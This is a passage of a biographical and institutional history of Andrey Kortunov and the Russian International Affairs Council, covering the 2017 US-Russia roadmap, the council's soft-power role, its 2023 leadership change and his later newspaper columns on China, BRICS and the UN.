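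Ivanov spoke at the Washington presentation on 24 March 2017, and the report came out in August. That month President Donald Trump signed a law that widened sanctions on Russia and made them harder to lift, which left the economic chapter's second scenario a long way off. RIAC and CSIS also presented the roadmap in a US Congress office. When they brought experts together again in Moscow in October, "the mood was grim", according to CSIS's *Policy Priorities in U.S.-Russia Relations*. All the participants thought relations were dire and could get worse, but they disagreed about the cause. The Americans blamed the Ukraine crisis, and the Russians blamed a failure to take care of Russia's security since the end of the Cold War.

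One of the roadmap's proposals came about in May 2018, when the International Maritime Organization approved voluntary shipping routes through the Bering Strait that the United States and Russia had put forward together. The US Coast Guard had been studying such routes since 2010, so little credit for them belongs to the roadmap. Its clearest result was that the two institutes kept meeting, including at another seminar in Washington in October 2018.

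Kortunov continued to argue for contact. "We Will Have to Return to Dialogue" (title translated), which he wrote with Malcolm Chalmers of RUSI, was one of the main articles on RIAC's website in 2018. Another discussed whether Russia would return to Europe, a question from his 1992 paper.

### Independent expertise and soft power

RIAC is commonly described either as a channel through which independent Russian experts could talk to foreigners and to their own government, or as an instrument of soft power, meant to make Russia more attractive and its policies more acceptable abroad.

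The council's own documents openly support the second description. The 2018 report gives the purpose of its programmes as applied research to realise Russia's foreign-policy interests and develop ways of promoting them. In 2014 its tasks included "information support for Russian foreign policy" and finding out what foreign partners thought of Russian initiatives. RIAC's current list of activities includes analysis in the interests of foreign-policy agencies and Russian companies. The foreign minister was in charge of the trustees and most of the money came from a subsidy, so the council could hardly have been independent in the way that a university or a privately endowed institute can be.

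Still, RIAC's publications and choice of speakers went well beyond government messaging. The roadmap carried RIAC's name, and its economic chapter, by the former American diplomat William Courtney and the Russian economist Victor Supyan, quoted the US State Department's judgement that Russian courts were "heavily biased in favor of the state". Its summary described the annexation of Crimea, from the American perspective, as Europe's first military seizure of another state's territory since the Second World War. In April 2018 Kortunov opened a discussion of Syria's reconstruction with Tatyana Lokshina of Human Rights Watch, which had strongly criticised Russian bombing there.

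These examples have limits, because the sharpest statements about Russia came from American sources or appeared as the American view, and a joint report for readers in Washington is not the same as criticism of the Kremlin at home. Such candour was also useful to the state. Foreign experts would have had little reason to talk to an institute that only repeated the official line, and the foreign ministry would have learned little from one. The people who thanked RIAC for its work in 2014 give some idea of its range. They included Jane Harman, the head of the Wilson Center; Nicholas Burns, a former American diplomat; the nationalist politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky; and a senior official from the interior ministry's department for combating extremism.

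The two descriptions therefore conflict less than they seem to. RIAC was a state-sponsored body whose value to its sponsors depended on giving experts some freedom. How much influence those experts had is less clear. Lavrov wrote in the 2023 report that his ministry gave "constant attention" to the council's recommendations, but he chaired the council's trustees and named no recommendation that the ministry had adopted.

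This arrangement also needed foreign partners, and RIAC lost many of them because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In 2014 it had listed six American think tanks and foundations as partners, along with institutes in Sweden, Italy and France. In April 2022 the justice ministry cancelled the registration of the Moscow offices of several organisations that had worked with the council, including the Carnegie Endowment, Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation and Human Rights Watch. The 2023 report describes a year of "serious restructuring". Its overview of the council's work covers China, India, the Middle East, Africa, Latin America and Russia's partners in the Eurasian Economic Union, and names no American or EU institute. By December 2023 Inozemtsev was no longer on the list of members, and Trenin had moved to an institute of the Academy of Sciences.

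RIAC's annual reports show that much of what Kortunov had built there since 2011 had gone, but that its audience in Russia was larger than ever. Visits to the website rose from 7.3 million in 2021 to 18.3 million in 2022, which the council attributed partly to Russians looking for expert analysis as the international situation worsened. Because the reports are institutional documents, they are no guide to what Kortunov himself expected before the invasion or thought of it afterwards.

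## The change of director in 2023 and Kortunov's later roles

On 2 February 2023 Kortunov led a forum on Indian–Russian relations in New Delhi with Vijay Thakur Singh, the head of the Indian Council of World Affairs. The Russian Embassy in India's *The Indian Council of World Affairs and the Russian International Affairs Council* (2023) lists Kortunov as director general of RIAC. Ivan Timofeev, formerly the programme director, had that title by 11 May, when he spoke at a legal forum in St Petersburg, according to RIAC's *News*.

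The change almost certainly came on 14 March, when RIAC's members met. RIAC's *General Meeting* lists elections for both president and director general on that day's agenda but doesn't give the results. Igor Ivanov was still president in December, so the members presumably re-elected him and chose Timofeev to replace Kortunov.

RIAC's *Ivan Timofeev*, his page on the council's website, does not show when he became director general. It gives him that title beside comments from as early as July 2018, almost five years before Kortunov left the job. It also lists him as a doctor of political science in 2018, eight years before MGIMO awarded him the degree. The site evidently attaches people's current titles to everything they have written for it.

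Neither RIAC's notice of the March meeting nor its account of the presidium's 24 May session (RIAC, 2023) gives a reason for the change. The May session approved the council's structure and staffing for the year and its plans for the second half. The change may have been routine. Presidium members serve four-year terms, and Kortunov's twelve years would make exactly three terms if the same rule applied to him. The president's post came up for election on the same day as the change of director, the new director general came from inside the council, and Kortunov stayed on in another role.

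None of this rules out pressure from above, since the foreign minister chaired the trustees. But no source connects the change with Kortunov's views on the war in Ukraine, and the council probably would not have kept him as academic director for another two years if it had wanted to distance itself from him.

Unlike Kortunov, his successor Timofeev specialises in economic sanctions. Timofeev has taught at MGIMO since 2009 and has led the political economy programme of the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian forum for foreign-policy experts, since 2015. By 2023 sanctions affected most of Russia's dealings with the outside world, and RIAC listed them among the subjects common to all its programmes.

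### The restructuring of RIAC's work

In its annual report for 2023, RIAC attributes the year's "serious restructuring" to large shifts in world politics, "new conceptual frameworks for Russia's foreign policy", and a review of the council's first twelve years. The new frameworks probably include the Foreign Policy Concept that Putin approved on 31 March, two weeks after the general meeting. The passage is about the council's research and events, and doesn't mention the change of director. The restructuring may well be related to it, because new chief executives often reorganise, but the report doesn't show how much of the plan was Timofeev's and how much he inherited.

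The Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, was central to the programme. RIAC sent the economy ministry draft proposals for the union's next strategic plan and ran expert seminars alongside meetings of the union's heads of government. In India, where its main partner was in New Delhi, the council also began working with think tanks in Mumbai and Bangalore. Its annual conference with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took place in Beijing in June, for the first time since the pandemic, and delegations from three newer Chinese partners came to Moscow.

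Contacts with Western experts continued, at least for a while. On 28 March 2023 former diplomats, military figures and other experts met online for a regular discussion of Russia–NATO relations, the sixth that year. On 30 and 31 March RIAC held a round table in Istanbul with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The overview in the annual report omits both events, though it mentions individual think tanks in Minsk and Mumbai. The overview is therefore an incomplete record of RIAC's work in 2023 and is more useful as evidence of how the council wanted to present that work.

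The council's readership didn't shift east with its programme either. Visits to its website rose by almost 70 per cent, to 30.9 million, in the year to October 2023. The United States accounted for 12.9 per cent of them, second only to Russia, and China for 1.9 per cent. Some of the visitors counted as American may have been Russians using software that hides their location, and Chinese readers had other ways to follow Russian experts.

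### Academic director

The 2023 report lists two executives, Ivanov and Timofeev. Kortunov appears only in the list of members, as "Academic Director, RIAC". His post was evidently outside the council's top management, and the report doesn't describe its duties.

About a dozen members on the same list were academic directors, including two of Kortunov's old colleagues, Sergey Rogov at ISKRAN and Sergei Karaganov at a faculty of the Higher School of Economics. Rogov had been ISKRAN's director before he took the title. The Academy's institutes for Latin America and for social science information each had both a director and an academic director. These examples suggest that in Russia the title usually goes to a senior scholar, often a former head, who advises on research and adds to the institution's prestige while somebody else manages it, and Kortunov's position fits this pattern.

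His main publication for RIAC in the first year was *Russian-Chinese Dialogue: Model 2023*, the ninth in a series of annual reports. His co-authors included Feng Yujun of Fudan University in Shanghai and Kirill Babaev, the director of the Academy's China institute. The report assessed the results of the two countries' cooperation in 2022 and 2023, and the three partner institutions presented it in Moscow on 6 July. Because it was a joint report, it is weak evidence of Kortunov's own opinions, and his newspaper columns are a better source for them.

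### Columns on China, BRICS and the United Nations

Most of Kortunov's columns that can be dated appeared in *Global Times*, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*. His author page there lists twenty between the March 2023 meeting and 20 October 2024, about one a month. In May 2022 he had told the paper's readers that Russia must prepare for a long confrontation with a united West, but that the world was fortunately "much larger than the Collective West". Much of what he later wrote for the paper was about the non-Western world.

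In February 2023, just before he gave up the directorship, Kortunov wrote about the West's attempt to isolate Russia over Ukraine. He argued that Western unity was not enough, because Russia would become a true pariah only if many countries of the Global South joined in. The headline credited those countries with "resilience". This was a reasonable account of the diplomacy, though a country can refuse to join sanctions without approving of the invasion.

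Kortunov wrote about China more often than about any other country. In August 2024 he disputed the view, popular in the West, that closer cooperation was gradually turning Russia into China's junior partner, in an article with a headline describing this view as a distortion. His 1992 paper had described the same worry among the Slavophiles about Russia's relations with the West.

In January 2024 Kortunov hoped that the two countries' partnership could move that year from "basic cooperation to more advanced forms of collaboration", which implies that much of it was still basic. In April 2023 he had argued that their work on global problems should be as open as possible to others, including countries of the Global North. This allowed for cooperation with the West at a time when few people on either side were pursuing it.

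In May 2024 Kortunov also proposed that Russia, China and India consult one another on strategic stability, the subject that Rogov and Sharon Squassoni had discussed for the US–Russian roadmap. He thought such talks would build trust between Beijing and New Delhi and contribute to world peace. They would be difficult, since India and China have a disputed border and each regards the other's weapons as a threat. The proposal was consistent with his warning in December 2020 that Moscow should not treat the two countries as separate priorities between which it had to choose.

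Kortunov was more cautious about BRICS (the group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) than many of its supporters. In August 2023 he recommended that the group admit new members gradually and concentrate on its capacity to get things done. Three days later its leaders invited six countries at once. By October 2024, when Russia hosted the summit in Kazan, he was arguing that BRICS could change from a club into a "global lab". He warned that this would take political commitment, persistence and stamina, and that one summit would not achieve it, though Kazan could be an important step.

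In June 2023 he gave almost the opposite advice to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body that includes Russia, China and India. He wanted it to keep adding members, discuss even its most divisive problems and resist a narrow focus. He considered it an organic part of a new security order in Eurasia, so he presumably saw its breadth as an advantage. It is less clear why a large and quarrelsome membership should weaken the other organisation but suit this one.

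The column on the United Nations is the most interesting politically. In September 2024 the UN held a Summit of the Future, which adopted a long declaration on subjects from development to Security Council reform. Russia tried to amend the text at the last moment and failed. Three days later Kortunov wrote that the summit, "with all the reservations one might have" about its results, could be an important step in the right direction. He was noticeably warmer about the declaration than Russia's diplomats were, though he was hardly breaking with his government.

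After a defence conference in Beijing in the autumn of 2023, Kortunov called for a move from a balance of powers to a "balance of interests", and thought humanity's survival in this century might depend on it. Gorbachev had used the same phrase, and the idea is also close to the argument of Kortunov's 1988 article in *Kommunist*.

In his columns for the Communist Party newspaper, Kortunov compared Joe Biden's foreign policy to a sophisticated smartphone with a weak battery, and blamed the United States for leading an arms race. In March 2024 he found "valuable guidance" in the Global Civilization Initiative, Xi Jinping's programme for exchanges between cultures. None of the summaries on his author page criticises China. The columns are good evidence of what he was willing to argue in public. But the newspaper was unlikely to print criticism of China, so little can be inferred from its absence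 about what he thought in private or wrote for Russian readers.

### Technology

Three of Kortunov's columns from 2024 touch on technological competition with the United States. In February he wrote that humankind had to choose the "Star Trek path over the Star Wars path" in space, presumably meaning joint exploration over military rivalry. In June he argued that high tariffs would not fix America's structural problems, and that Washington needed a long-term strategy to rebuild its industry. In July he asked whether a race to build ice-breakers was about to start, and called it good news that the West might lack the resources and political will for a large-scale race against Moscow and Beijing. The 2017 roadmap, by contrast, had sought Arctic arrangements that suited both Russia and the United States.

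None of the 48 columns by Kortunov that *Global Times* lists from July 2020 to October 2024 has a headline about artificial intelligence. RIAC published a working paper on the international and social consequences of artificial intelligence in 2018, while Kortunov was director general. Its arguments cannot be credited to him, because Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018) wrote it, with Ivanov as editor-in-chief and Timofeev among the other editors.

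### Leaving the post and current affiliations

Kortunov stopped being academic director in 2025, according to his biography from the PIR Center, a Moscow institute that works on security and nuclear nonproliferation. The biography does not give a month, a reason or a new employer. The centre is well placed to know, because Kortunov has sat on its advisory board since 2003 and its founder, Vladimir Orlov, was a fellow member of RIAC in 2023.

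On 31 March 2026 RIAC's general meeting ended Ivanov's term as president early, at his own request, and elected Dmitry Trenin to replace him, according to the council's notice. *New chief of Russia's premium think tank calls for positive balance*, in the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior, dates the election to 1 April, but the council's own record is the better source. Kortunov had left his post at least three months earlier, and nothing connects his departure with Ivanov's. Lavrov was still chairman of the trustees at the March meeting, and Timofeev was still director general that summer.

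In an interview with the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that week, Trenin called for a "positive balance" between China and India to stop the Americans, or anyone else, from using India against China and so indirectly against Russia. Kortunov had wanted something similar in 2024, but he had emphasised trust between the two countries.

As of late 2026, Kortunov's documented affiliations are membership of RIAC and a seat on the PIR Center's advisory board. The PIR Center also describes him as a columnist for *Izvestia* and *Global Times*, and as a member of committees and boards of trustees at several Russian and international organisations, which it doesn't name. An older RUSI biography describes these committee and board positions in almost the same words, so some of them may have lapsed.

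RUSI, the Carnegie Council in New York and the Carnegie Endowment still list Kortunov as director general of RIAC, more than three years after he gave up the post. *Global Times* lists him as academic director, which was correct when he wrote his 2024 columns but has been out of date since 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's Russian-language page on his successor, Timofeev, still lists Timofeev as programme director.
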